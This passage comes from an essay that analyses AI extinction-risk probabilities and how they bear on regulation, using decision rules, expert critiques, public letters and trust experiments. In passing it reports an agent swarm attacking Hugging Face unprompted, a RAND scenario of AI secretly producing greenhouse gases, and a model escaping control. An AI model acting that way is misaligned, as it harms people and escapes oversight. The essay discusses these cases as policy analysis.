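The reply works only if the question is fixed, though. People with different values will interpret "Will AI cause extinction or a similarly bad outcome?" differently, because they may disagree about which outcomes are similarly bad. Even a question with a descriptive endpoint won't always get a stable answer. The surveys suggest that many researchers have no settled probability in mind and form one when asked, partly based on the wording. This doesn't bring their values into the answer, but it lets whoever writes the questionnaire influence the result. Asking the same question in several ways is the best available check, because a probability that doubles when one phrase changes isn't very reliable.

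The reply also doesn't help people who receive an answer to a question they would not have asked. If a government asks only about deaths, it can get excellent figures and never learn that AI may leave millions of people under permanent surveillance. Every figure could be value-free while the report as a whole reflects the view that survival is what matters. An adviser can reduce the problem by publishing results for several endpoints, as METR did, but readers will then be tempted to pick the one they like.

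The choice is less arbitrary when the decision is clear. Suppose the town will finish a replacement dam in three years, and the residents are deciding whether to move out until then. The engineer should give them the chance of a failure in the next three years, which is about 1.5%, rather than the figure for next year or for the century. If the town has not yet agreed to build a replacement, the residents will first have to say how long they mean to stay.

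## From an extinction probability to a call for regulation

Suppose the town could reinforce its dam by draining the reservoir for a year. The engineer puts the chance of failure within ten years at 5%, but to decide, the residents also need to know how much the work would lower it. A fall to 1% might justify a year without the reservoir, while a fall to 4.9% probably wouldn't. Likewise, anyone who argues from the risk of extinction to a law about AI needs to compare the risk with and without that law.

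### A simple decision rule

Let p0 be the probability of a disaster if the government does not adopt a policy, and p1 the probability if it does. Let L be the loss if the disaster happens. Let C be the full cost of the policy, including the benefits people give up, such as earlier access to new medicines.

- Without the policy, the expected loss is p0 × L.
- With the policy, it is p1 × L, plus the cost C.

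The policy is the better choice if the second total is smaller, which means that

**(p0 − p1) × L > C**

(If the policy would remove the danger completely, p1 is zero and this is the earlier threshold for acting on a danger, in different symbols.)

A policy that lowers the chance of extinction from 10% to 9% is worth any cost up to 1% of L. So is one that lowers it from 50% to 49%, because the policy's value depends only on the size of the reduction. Someone who says "There is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, so regulation is worth almost any price" assumes that the regulation would remove much of the 10%.

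L and C have to be in the same units, so suppose an official counts lives. About 8 billion people are alive now, and 1% of that is 80 million. If C is 100 million lives, because the policy would delay new medicines, she should reject it. Her colleague also counts the people who will be born if humanity survives, and puts them at 92 billion over the next few centuries. His L is 100 billion lives, and 1% of that is 1 billion, which is ten times C. The two officials agree about the risk, the medicines and the number of future births, but they disagree about whether it is a loss if people are never born, and no forecast can settle that.

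Counting future generations may raise C too. A delay of a few years mostly affects people alive now, but a permanent ban would deny the same cures to everyone born later.

A large enough L seems to justify anything. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* complains that almost any sacrifice looks tolerable when weighed against extinction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God. But a huge L doesn't in itself favour regulation. If reducing the risk by a billionth is worth any sacrifice, then a law that accidentally raises it by a billionth is a calamity. Nobody can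 estimate a law's effect that precisely, so someone with an enormous L may not know whether to support the law or oppose it.

### What P(doom) leaves out

*P(doom)* is the informal name for a person's probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is an example. It can't be used as either p0 or p1, because he did not say what he expected governments to do in the meantime. Applying the rule requires a pair of *policy-conditional forecasts*, which are the probability of catastrophe if a government adopts a stated policy and the probability if it doesn't.

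A forecaster who doesn't specify a policy is averaging over the policies she expects. Suppose Ana and Ben both think there is a 90% chance that governments will regulate AI strictly.

| | Risk without strict regulation | Risk with it | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 2% | 3.8% |
| Ben | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Ana's 3.8% combines a 90% chance of regulation, with a 2% risk of extinction, and a 10% chance of no regulation, with a 20% risk. She and Ben would appear to agree in a survey, but she thinks regulation removes nine-tenths of the danger and he thinks it does nothing. If a lobbyist quoted her 3.8% to show that regulation is unnecessary, he would be using a number that is low because she expects regulation. A reader of Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* similarly argued that some optimistic forecasts probably assume governments will ban or curb the technology.

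Another reader, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, gave the example of asteroids. If we were certain to deflect any asteroid on course for Earth, the chance that one would wipe us out would be about zero, and it would be absurd to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. The commenter argued that AI has no usable baseline, because companies make their systems controllable partly to satisfy customers, so nobody can say what the risk would be without any precautions. This is true, but a government doesn't need that figure, because it has to compare a future with a particular law to a future without it, and companies will take some precautions in both.

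Even policy-conditional forecasts can mislead. If governments regulated strictly only after a frightening accident, strict laws would tend to appear in the futures where AI had turned out more dangerous. A forecaster who thought regulation helped could then honestly give a higher probability of disaster with regulation than without it. The rule requires an estimate of how much adopting the law would change the probability of disaster in otherwise identical circumstances.

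Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, objects to the bare probability for a related reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments choose to do, so AI is not a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds.

### Agreement without a shared probability

People can disagree widely about P(doom) and still support the same law. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the median estimate of the risk was 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. Suppose both groups think that compulsory safety tests would remove a twentieth of the risk. The concerned group then expects a reduction of one percentage point, and the sceptics expect 0.006 points. If the tests cost 0.001% of L, both groups should want them. But the sceptics should oppose a pause that costs 0.25%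 of L, even if it would remove the whole risk, because they put that risk at only 0.12%.

Whether a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for very similar policies, as another of Hanania's readers thought, depends on what the policies cost. If a treaty would halve the risk, it is worth up to 1% of L to someone who starts from 2% and up to 8.5% of L to someone who starts from 17%. They will agree about any treaty that costs less than 1% or more than 8.5% of L, and disagree about those in between.

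Some people want regulation without accepting any estimate of the probability of extinction. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told AFP that percentage predictions of doom are "absolutely unscientific", but also urged governments to regulate AI, according to Gulf News.

### The premises in between

In the same report, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called for a licensing regime like those for aviation and medicine. He would need further premises to get from a P(doom) to that recommendation. The table marks each premise as factual, evaluative or mixed.

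| Premise | Version for a licensing law | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Licensing would lower the chance of catastrophe by a certain amount. | Factual |
| Size of the loss | People who are not yet born count as much as people alive now. | Evaluative |
| Side effects | Licensing would delay some medicines and protect big companies from small rivals, and these effects are bad to a certain degree. | Mixed |
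| Who bears the costs | Patients and small companies would lose most, and it is fair to ask this of them. | Mixed |
| Attitude to uncertainty | Officials should minimise expected loss, even when the probabilities are rough guesses. | Evaluative |
| Legitimate coercion | The state may punish people who train powerful models without a licence. | Evaluative |

The effectiveness premise is factual but very hard to establish, because the effect of a restriction depends on who obeys it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone. If that is right,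 a pause by one company might raise the risk even though a pause by all of them might lower it.

Forceful language can disguise a claim about effectiveness. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI laws wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" kind of mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe. They then called on the companies to set up a pacing framework at once. The first statement is a prediction, and a critic can test it by looking for other mechanisms that could prevent a catastrophe. Even if the prediction is true, pacing may still have a poor chance of working.

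The rule adds up gains and losses no matter who gets them, and many people think this leaves out something important. In an interview for The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz compared technology executives to the bankers of 2008, because the people who carry most of the risk do not make the decisions. On her view, a gamble could be wrong even if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms.

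Attitudes to uncertainty matter when the estimates are vague. Suppose one policy is known to lower the risk by one percentage point, and another has an even chance of lowering it by two points or by nothing. The rule ranks them equally because the expected reduction is the same. A cautious minister might prefer the first without misunderstanding the evidence.

An official could accept the first five premises and still reject the last because she thinks the state has no right to stop people writing software. Others think the state has a duty to stop companies endangering strangers, even when they expect this to do slightly more harm than good overall.

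### Five recommendations taken apart

The best-known public statements about AI risk differ mainly in which of these premises they require. The 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, requires the least. In a single sentence, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

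The word "should" makes the statement a recommendation, but the signatories gave no probability, named no policy and did not say who should act. They assumed that there is a risk and that people can reduce it, and they made the value judgment that it deserves attention comparable to that given to other disasters. An executive who wants public money for safety research and a campaigner who wants a ban can both sign, so a signature does not show that the signatory favours regulation. The organisers kept the statement short to open up discussion, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

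"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of July 2026, contains a fuller argument. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprints it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. In outline it runs:

1. AI companies believe that they could be close to automating AI research, and there is a real risk that AI will then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. (Factual)
2. Society may need to buy time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down, and the tools for slowing everyone down do not exist. (Mostly factual, though "need" depends on an aim)
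3. AI's potential benefits are worth realising, and the option of slowing down is worth having. (Evaluative, and partly unstated)
4. So the US government should support an international effort to develop the tools.

The signatories asked for the means to slow down if it "ever becomes necessary", as Nolan (2026) put it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Having the option to slow down requires less sacrifice than slowing down, so people can support it with less confidence in the danger. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed although he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary. His colleague Leo Gao signed because he thought that people must coordinate to slow down to survive. Someone who thinks governments would misuse the tools will see greater drawbacks in the option than either of them did.

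Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI is likely to kill everyone, objected that the letter's phrase "To realize AI's potential" treats AI as a good thing that needs a little care, when its potential includes human extinction. He also thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security failures, while many signatories meant the end of humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was deliberately ambiguous, and defended this as the way to get so many signatures. The ambiguity doesn't weaken the request, since either kind of risk could justify building the tools, but it makes the letter poor evidence of how many AI researchers fear extinction.

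In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that companies slow the rate at which they improve their models. His two main factual reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without being asked to. He worried that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

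Amodei also addressed p0 − p1 with a policy-conditional forecast, though he gave no numbers. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. In his view, researchers can learn much from current models, so an extra year or two spent studying them "could greatly reduce the risk".

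He was equally open about C, since he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If a slowdown postponed those cures by a year and 20 million people died as a result, that would be 0.25% of the 8 billion people alive. Even someone who ignores future generations should then accept the delay if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points. For anyone who starts from Hubinger's 10%, a slowdown that would "greatly reduce" the risk would easily lower it by more than that.

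The essay has value premises too. Amodei calls building AI too fast "reckless", and he wants to preserve America's lead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* highlights his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. A reader in Beijing could accept everything he wrote about swarms and still reject that condition.

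In the November sequel, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits on self-improving AI, but he called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. One of his reasons was that AI can be built safely, and he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts the safety claim more than he argues for it. The claim is also partly evaluative, like any claim that something is safe, and Amodei concedes that the risk can't fall to zero.

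The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is the most restrictive of these texts. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The first condition is not a purely scientific question, because scientists who agreed about every probability might still disagree about what counts as safe. It also puts the burden of proof on developers. The second is a condition of legitimacy, so the ban would stay if the public refused to accept a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe.

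This recommendation does not depend on P(doom). The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* lists economic displacement, lost freedoms and the erosion of dignity before extinction, and someone who thinks extinction is impossible could sign because of those concerns. *New statement calls for not building superintelligence* reports that the organisers' poll found 64% in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo. The poll is evidence of public support for the ban, but it can't show that the majority is right. The signatories also did not weigh the ban against the losses it would cause (C), such as the loss of a drug that superintelligence might discover and that is a patient's only hope.

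People who advise against slowing down need value premises as well. President Trump has said that he doesn't want restrictions that would make the United States "come in second to China", and he answered Amodei's proposal with "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A fuller version might be:

1. Restrictions would slow American companies more than Chinese ones. (Factual)
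2. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage over the others. (Factual)
3. Keeping that advantage matters more than any reduction in risk that the restrictions would bring. (Evaluative)
4. So the United States should not restrict its companies.

The first premise would not hold for a treaty that China signed and inspectors could enforce. The third premise is as contestable as anything in the Statement on Superintelligence, but it is easy to overlook because the recommendation is to leave things as they are.

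### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay in 2024 and reissued it in autumn 2026, when estimates of P(doom) were widely reported. They argue that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform government policy. In the new preface they say that they don't accuse forecasters of meaning to mislead anyone, and that they approve of quantitative forecasts in general. Narayanan advises one of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects.

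The objection combines a claim about evidence with a claim about legitimacy. According to the first, a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that her number is right, and all of them fail here:

- **Past cases.** An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers. Extinct animals and the industrial revolution are too unlike superintelligence to be used in the same way.
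- **Theory.** Astronomers can calculate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid from the frequency of small impacts and the physics of large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its governance will develop.
- **Track record.** People may trust a forecaster who has often been right before, even if she can't explain her method. But skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction.

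Narayanan and Kapoor add that a track record may not reveal a habit of exaggerating small risks. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good except that he never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster scores better on one standard measure, and about a trillion on another.

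The problem is smaller than these figures suggest. An examiner could give both forecasters the same questions and compare only those on which they disagree. After about a thousand such questions, roughly five of the events would have happened, while the rival's answers implied ten, which is usually enough to show that his forecasts are less accurate. A thousand questions about rare events is still a lot, and success with them would not show that either forecaster understands superintelligence. The lack of similar cases is therefore a stronger objection than the difficulty of measuring accuracy.

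Estimates of extinction risk vary widely, which supports the claim about evidence. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the forecasters' median estimate was 0.38%. The organisers reported that few people changed their minds.

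The claim about legitimacy is a principle of political morality. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject. Officials who act on a probability must be able to explain it to those the policy restricts, such as companies no longer allowed to release their models openly. Such a company cannot examine the reasoning behind a probability if the only explanation is that experts feel it is about 10%.

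Either of these claims could be true without the other. Suppose a company's confidential tests gave excellent evidence that a model was about to escape its control. Citizens could not assess that evidence until somebody published the tests. Or suppose nobody has good evidence either way, and voters who fully understand this choose a party that promises to pause AI. The probabilities would be as unreliable as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, but many people would consider the pause legitimate. A better forecasting method would answer the first claim, but it would answer the second only if citizens could follow the method or check its record.

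In their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept the same expected-utility reasoning for biological risks and agree that governments spend far too little on preparing for pandemics. They cite a 2019 report that warned of a pandemic that might destroy nearly 5% of the world economy and put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. If the world economy is $100 trillion a year, a 5% loss is $5 trillion. Preparation at $2 for each of 8 billion people costs $16 billion a year, so it would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a pandemic by about a third of a percentage point. Officials can use records of past epidemics to debate whether preparation would reduce the risk that much, but they have nothing comparable for superintelligence.

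For AI, the two recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates of extinction risk and helpful on balance even if that risk is negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they consider unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

### The case for numbers, and for acting without them

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that people can't avoid forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor say restrictions are likely to increase the risk, and they recommend policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. Words like "negligible" hide a disagreement, because people attach very different probabilities to them.

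Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that people also react differently to numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by calling herself an optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%. But her remark supports Hickman's case. Her figure let everyone see that she differed from other optimists about the danger, about what counts as optimism, or both, which nobody would have noticed if she had said only that she was optimistic.

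An example of Hickman's also shows, though she doesn't mention it, that putting numbers on beliefs can expose inconsistencies between them. She imagines a sceptic who puts the probability of extinction from AI at one in a million. He sees a 1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down the American power grid for a day, and if that happened, he would raise his estimate to one in a thousand. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching one in a thousand already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times his total. He could not have found this mistake if he had said that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would leave him "more worried".

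Hickman also cites Metaculus's record on the invasion of Ukraine. In mid-December 2021 its forecasters put the chance of an invasion before 2023 at 34%, and on 11 February 2022 their estimate reached 70%, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is good evidence that forecasters can predict a war with few close precedents, but weak evidence about extinction, since wars and troop movements had happened before and forecasters could check their estimates within weeks. Her argument best supports using probabilities to compare views and track warning signs, and she says that the details of P(doom) matter less than the precursors of a catastrophe.

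Aryeh Englander, who was doing doctoral research on AI risk, replied differently in the comments on the essay, on the page then called AI Snake Oil. He argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, then nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and it isn't clear that leaving AI unrestricted is the right response. He accepted the test that a policy should be helpful even if the risk is negligible, but asked why it should not also have to be helpful if the risk is high.

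Doing nothing is one of the options the decision rule compares, and it too has an expected loss. A minister who refuses to regulate because the estimates are unreliable has chosen p0, whatever it is. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want the state to restrict freedom owe a justification that others don't. That principle is reasonable for laws about what people read or whom they marry, but it is less persuasive when the activity may endanger others. If a landowner wants to build a dam above a village, few people think the villagers must prove it unsafe before the state may inspect it. A company that builds superintelligence also relies on a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, namely that the company will stay in control of it.

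The comparison with the dam doesn't provide the missing probability of extinction, and it doesn't justify every restriction. Inspectors know a lot about dams, and a village that bans all dams gives up its water supply. Some policies, such as compulsory incident reports, pass both Narayanan and Kapoor's test and Englander's. The reports would help with fraud and hacking even if the risk of extinction is negligible, and would give early warning if it is high. A ban on superintelligence would be justified only if the danger is large enough or if other values, such as human control, are reason enough by themselves.

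Supporters of costlier policies can also describe how a catastrophe might happen, which citizens can assess more easily than a percentage. In November 2026, Breakthrough Journal published an essay by two self-described non-experts on AI who wanted people to examine such scenarios. They discussed a 2025 RAND Corporation study of ways AI could cause human extinction. RAND ruled out nuclear war, because there are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, but found it plausible that AI could secretly produce enough powerful greenhouse gases to do it. The two writers asked why an AI that could commandeer so much industry in secret could not build more warheads. They could raise that objection without any training in computer science because RAND had published its reasoning and not just a probability.

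## How audiences and experts mix facts with policy

The decision rule separates the estimate of a danger from the choice of what to do about it, but people who hear both at once may let one affect the other. A resident who hates the idea of leaving the valley may trust the engineer less once she recommends it, and may also start to doubt that the dam has a 5% chance of failing. If people commonly react like this, experts have a practical reason to keep advice out of their reports, whatever philosophers decide about facts and values. Researchers have tested both reactions, though mostly on topics other than AI.

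### Advice from Dr Wilson

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked Americans to read the biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts about climate change. They wrote six versions of the post. In the mildest, Wilson only reported evidence. In others, he discussed the pros and cons of several policies, or urged people to act without saying how. In the strongest, he backed a particular measure, either limiting emissions from coal-fired power stations or building nuclear ones. One of the researchers described the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*

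Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* reports that the sample of 1,235 was nationally representative. Readers found Wilson about as credible when he urged action or backed limits on coal as when he only reported evidence. His credibility fell only when he called for new nuclear plants. A specific recommendation therefore does not always reduce a scientist's credibility, since the limits on coal were specific too.

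The experiment measured what people thought of a stranger after a single post, so it can't show what years of campaigning would do to a real scientist's reputation. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned scientists not to take them as "a green light" to say anything they like.

Members of the same research group then tested whether it matters how controversial the policy is. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) gave 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. Some articles described only the dangers, while others added a mild proposal, such as signs about hand-washing in restaurants, or a contested one, such as compulsory flu vaccination.

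Readers rated Wilson's credibility on an eight-point scale. Calling for compulsory vaccination lowered his rating by 0.38 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation. But calling for a contested policy on severe weather raised it by 0.26 points, and mild proposals on severe weather and climate change raised it by almost 0.3. The contested policies on marijuana and climate change made no detectable difference. *Correction* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2019) revised several figures after errors were found in the data file, but every significant result remained significant.

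Controversy alone does not seem to explain the vaccination result. In an earlier test, people had rated compulsory vaccination the most controversial of the eight proposals, but they had rated the contested climate policy nearly as controversial, and advocating that policy did not hurt Wilson's standing with readers. Four topics are too few to show what sets the vaccination proposal apart, though it may matter that it would have forced something on the readers themselves.

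What people expect of scientists also seems to matter. Beall and colleagues describe an experiment by Rabinovich, Morton and Birney, who led some readers to believe that climate scientists aim to inform the public and others that they aim to persuade it. A purely informative message increased trust among readers who expected information and reduced it among those who expected persuasion. A message urging people to act had the opposite effects. An engineer hired by a town to recommend what to do may therefore lose no trust by doing so, while the same advice from an engineer hired only to measure might annoy people.

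### Scientists who state their values

Alexandrova wants researchers to state the value judgments behind their work. Some philosophers fear that doing so would make scientists look biased. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017) tested this concern in *Values in environmental research*, using the example of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical in plastic bottles and food cans that may interfere with hormones.

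Researchers recruited 494 Americans through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and showed each of them the last slide of a talk by a fictional Dr Riley Spence. Spence said on some slides that economic growth should be a top national priority, on others that public health should be, and on the rest he mentioned no priority. He then concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In a separate experiment with 482 people, he recommended stronger or weaker regulation instead.

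Mentioning economic growth lowered trust in Spence by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale when he reported a finding and by 1.05 points when he made a recommendation. Mentioning public health lowered it by 0.46 points when he reported a finding and by 0.27 points when he made a recommendation, though the 0.27-point drop could easily be chance.

The reactions also seemed to depend on the audience. Among people who put public health first, trust in Spence fell by 1.64 points if he put growth first and called BPA harmless. But these people also trusted him 0.92 points less when he shared their priority and found BPA harmful than when he reported that finding without mentioning values. They may have suspected that he had found what he wanted to find, since their trust did not fall significantly when he put health first and called BPA harmless. Nor did it fall when he put health first and recommended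 stronger regulation. This pattern suggests that people accept values in advice more readily than in findings, as a defender of the strict division would hope.

The pattern comes from small groups, though. The researchers split each sample by the participants' priorities and by Spence's conclusion, which left as few as 67 people in a group, and then compared three versions of the slide within each group. They called their results exploratory and asked others to repeat the work.

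In October 2021, Daniel Hicks, one of Betz's critics, and the cognitive psychologist Emilio Lobato repeated only the experiment on findings, with 988 Americans. They used a slightly different scale, on which participants rated from 1 to 7 how competent, honest and responsible Spence seemed. They also ran their own analysis on the 2017 data, which makes the two sets of results easier to compare.

| Difference in Spence's rating | 2017 data | 2021 data |
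|---|---|---|
| He states a priority, rather than none | −0.52 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| He finds BPA harmless, rather than harmful | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| He shares the participant's priority | +0.29 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |
| He puts health first, rather than growth | +0.41 | +0.62 |

The penalty for stating a value almost disappeared. The 95% interval for the new estimate runs from −0.28 to +0.04, so a small penalty is still possible but a half-point penalty is unlikely. Hicks and Lobato suggested that the pandemic had made people used to hearing scientists talk about protecting public health. This is a guess, since the two samples also came from different websites.

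The apparent benefit of sharing the audience's values may have arisen because most participants put health first, so a scientist who did the same usually agreed with them. Participants who put growth first also rated the scientist, Spence, about half a point higher when he put health first, although this estimate is imprecise. People seem to have preferred a scientist who values health, whether or not they shared that priority.

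In both studies, the conclusion mattered a great deal. Spence gained about a point by reporting that BPA is harmful, roughly eight times as much as he lost in 2021 by stating a value. Neither result necessarily applies to climate change or AI, which are far more political than BPA. The 2021 sample also had more than twice as many liberals as conservatives.

### An endorsement and a warning

Openly partisan advocacy can do more damage. In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. In a study published in 2023, the economist Floyd Zhang showed a summary of the endorsement to a random part of a large sample of Americans. Trump supporters who read it trusted *Nature* much less, and fewer of them asked for its articles on vaccines when he offered them. Biden supporters' trust hardly rose.

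Hicks (2023), in *The Nature endorsement and the value-free ideal*, argues that neither the endorsement nor Zhang's summary of it violated the value-free ideal. He is right, because an editorial about an election does not assess a hypothesis. Every article about vaccines in the journal could have followed the ideal, and the journal could still have lost those readers. Zhang's result therefore gives journals a reason to stay out of elections, but it is not a test of whether value-free research earns trust.

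A scientist who gives no policy advice may still not seem neutral. *Scientific risk communication about controversial issues influences public perceptions* reports an experiment on whether Americans guess a scientist's politics from the risks he discusses. The researchers expected a scientist who discussed the risks of marijuana to seem more conservative, and one who discussed the risks of climate change to seem more liberal, than one who discussed flu or severe weather. If people do guess this way, an AI researcher who gives only a probability of extinction may sound to some listeners like a supporter of regulation.

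### Solution aversion

People can also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed remedy. Campbell and Kay (2014) named this form of wishful thinking "solution aversion."

Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then evaluated a policy to deal with it. Among Republicans, 22% said they expected a rise at least that large when the policy was a carbon tax or another form of government regulation, compared with 55% when the policy relied on the free market and green technology. Democrats' answers did not differ between the two policies.

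Liberals reacted similarly to a policy they disliked. When Campbell and Kay presented looser gun laws as the answer to violent home break-ins, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how common such break-ins are.

A gap of 33 percentage points is very large, but each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. The researchers divided them by party and by policy, so each percentage can have come from a few dozen Republicans at most. Small samples often exaggerate an effect, and Campbell and Kay also wanted further research with larger samples.

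Another possible explanation, more flattering to Republicans, is that some of them saw the carbon tax as a sign that the forecaster had a political aim, and so trusted the forecast less. Discounting a source because it seems biased is not wishful thinking, even if the judgment of bias is mistaken. Researchers could rule this out by making clear that the forecast and the policy proposal came from unconnected people.

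In four experiments, Kafka, Campbell and Kay (2025), in *Solution spillover*, found that pairing an issue with a liberal or a conservative solution can make liberals and conservatives differ over how much the issue matters. This extends the original work but does not independently replicate it, because Campbell and Kay worked on both and the new experiments measured how important people considered an issue, not whether they believed the facts about it. Someone can accept the forecasts about climate change and still consider it a low priority.

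Outside experiments, it is hard to tell whether people's factual beliefs shape their policy views or the reverse. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) found that belief in climate change strongly predicted support for climate policy, especially among Republicans and independents. They acknowledged that doubts about climate change might reduce support for the policies, or that opposition to the policies might produce the doubts.

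Beliefs about whether a policy works raise the same difficulty. *Public acceptability of nudging and taxing to reduce consumption* examined attitudes to measures against drinking, smoking and overeating. Believing that a measure would be effective was the strongest predictor of accepting it. Yet in experiments, showing people evidence of effectiveness raised acceptance by only three to five percentage points, partly because most participants in the paper's new study still said the policy wouldn't work after reading that it did. Some people may have based their factual belief that a tax would fail on their dislike of it.

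### Fear of AI and support for rules

Surveys have found similar correlations for AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people chose between imaginary schemes of regulation that differed in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Those who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity preferred safety over innovation by a wider margin than others did. Their view of the risk made less difference to who they thought should regulate, or at what level. A politician who knows that people fear AI may therefore be able to predict what they want from regulation, but not which institution they would trust to provide it.

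*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a statistical model to estimate how people's survey answers go together. Of those who thought current rules were not strict enough, 59.8% were strongly concerned that AI could become uncontrollable, compared with 28.7% of those who thought the rules were appropriate. But even among people who thought current rules were *too* strict, 72.9% supported legal requirements on AI. Many people evidently want some law about AI for reasons other than a fear of losing control of it.

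The size of such correlations depends partly on how researchers measure support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a single score that averaged people's answers about bans on AI smarter than humans, the data centres that could train it, and sentience in robots. Someone might support the ban on robot sentience to spare machines from suffering, without fearing extinction.

Experts show a similar pattern. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training, professional experience or publications in AI. He asked when "we should build AGI", defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, but did not ask about regulation. He also asked how much they agreed, from 1 to 5, that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." The average answer was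 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who thought it should never be built.

This correlation between a forecast and a preference could have arisen in several ways:

- Experts who doubt the off switch may oppose AGI *because* they doubt it, which would be perfectly reasonable.
- Experts who want AGI soon, perhaps because they have spent their careers on it, may find it comfortable to believe in the off switch.
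- Something else may influence both answers. The AI safety researchers in the sample averaged only 1.29 on the off switch, compared with 2.93 for academics. They may have learned about the danger in their work, or chosen the work because they already feared it.

The correlation can't show which of these is right, and all three may be true of different people. Some of Field's other statements would produce a correlation by their wording alone. "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about" combines a forecast with a judgment about what deserves worry, so agreeing with it partly expresses an opinion about priorities.

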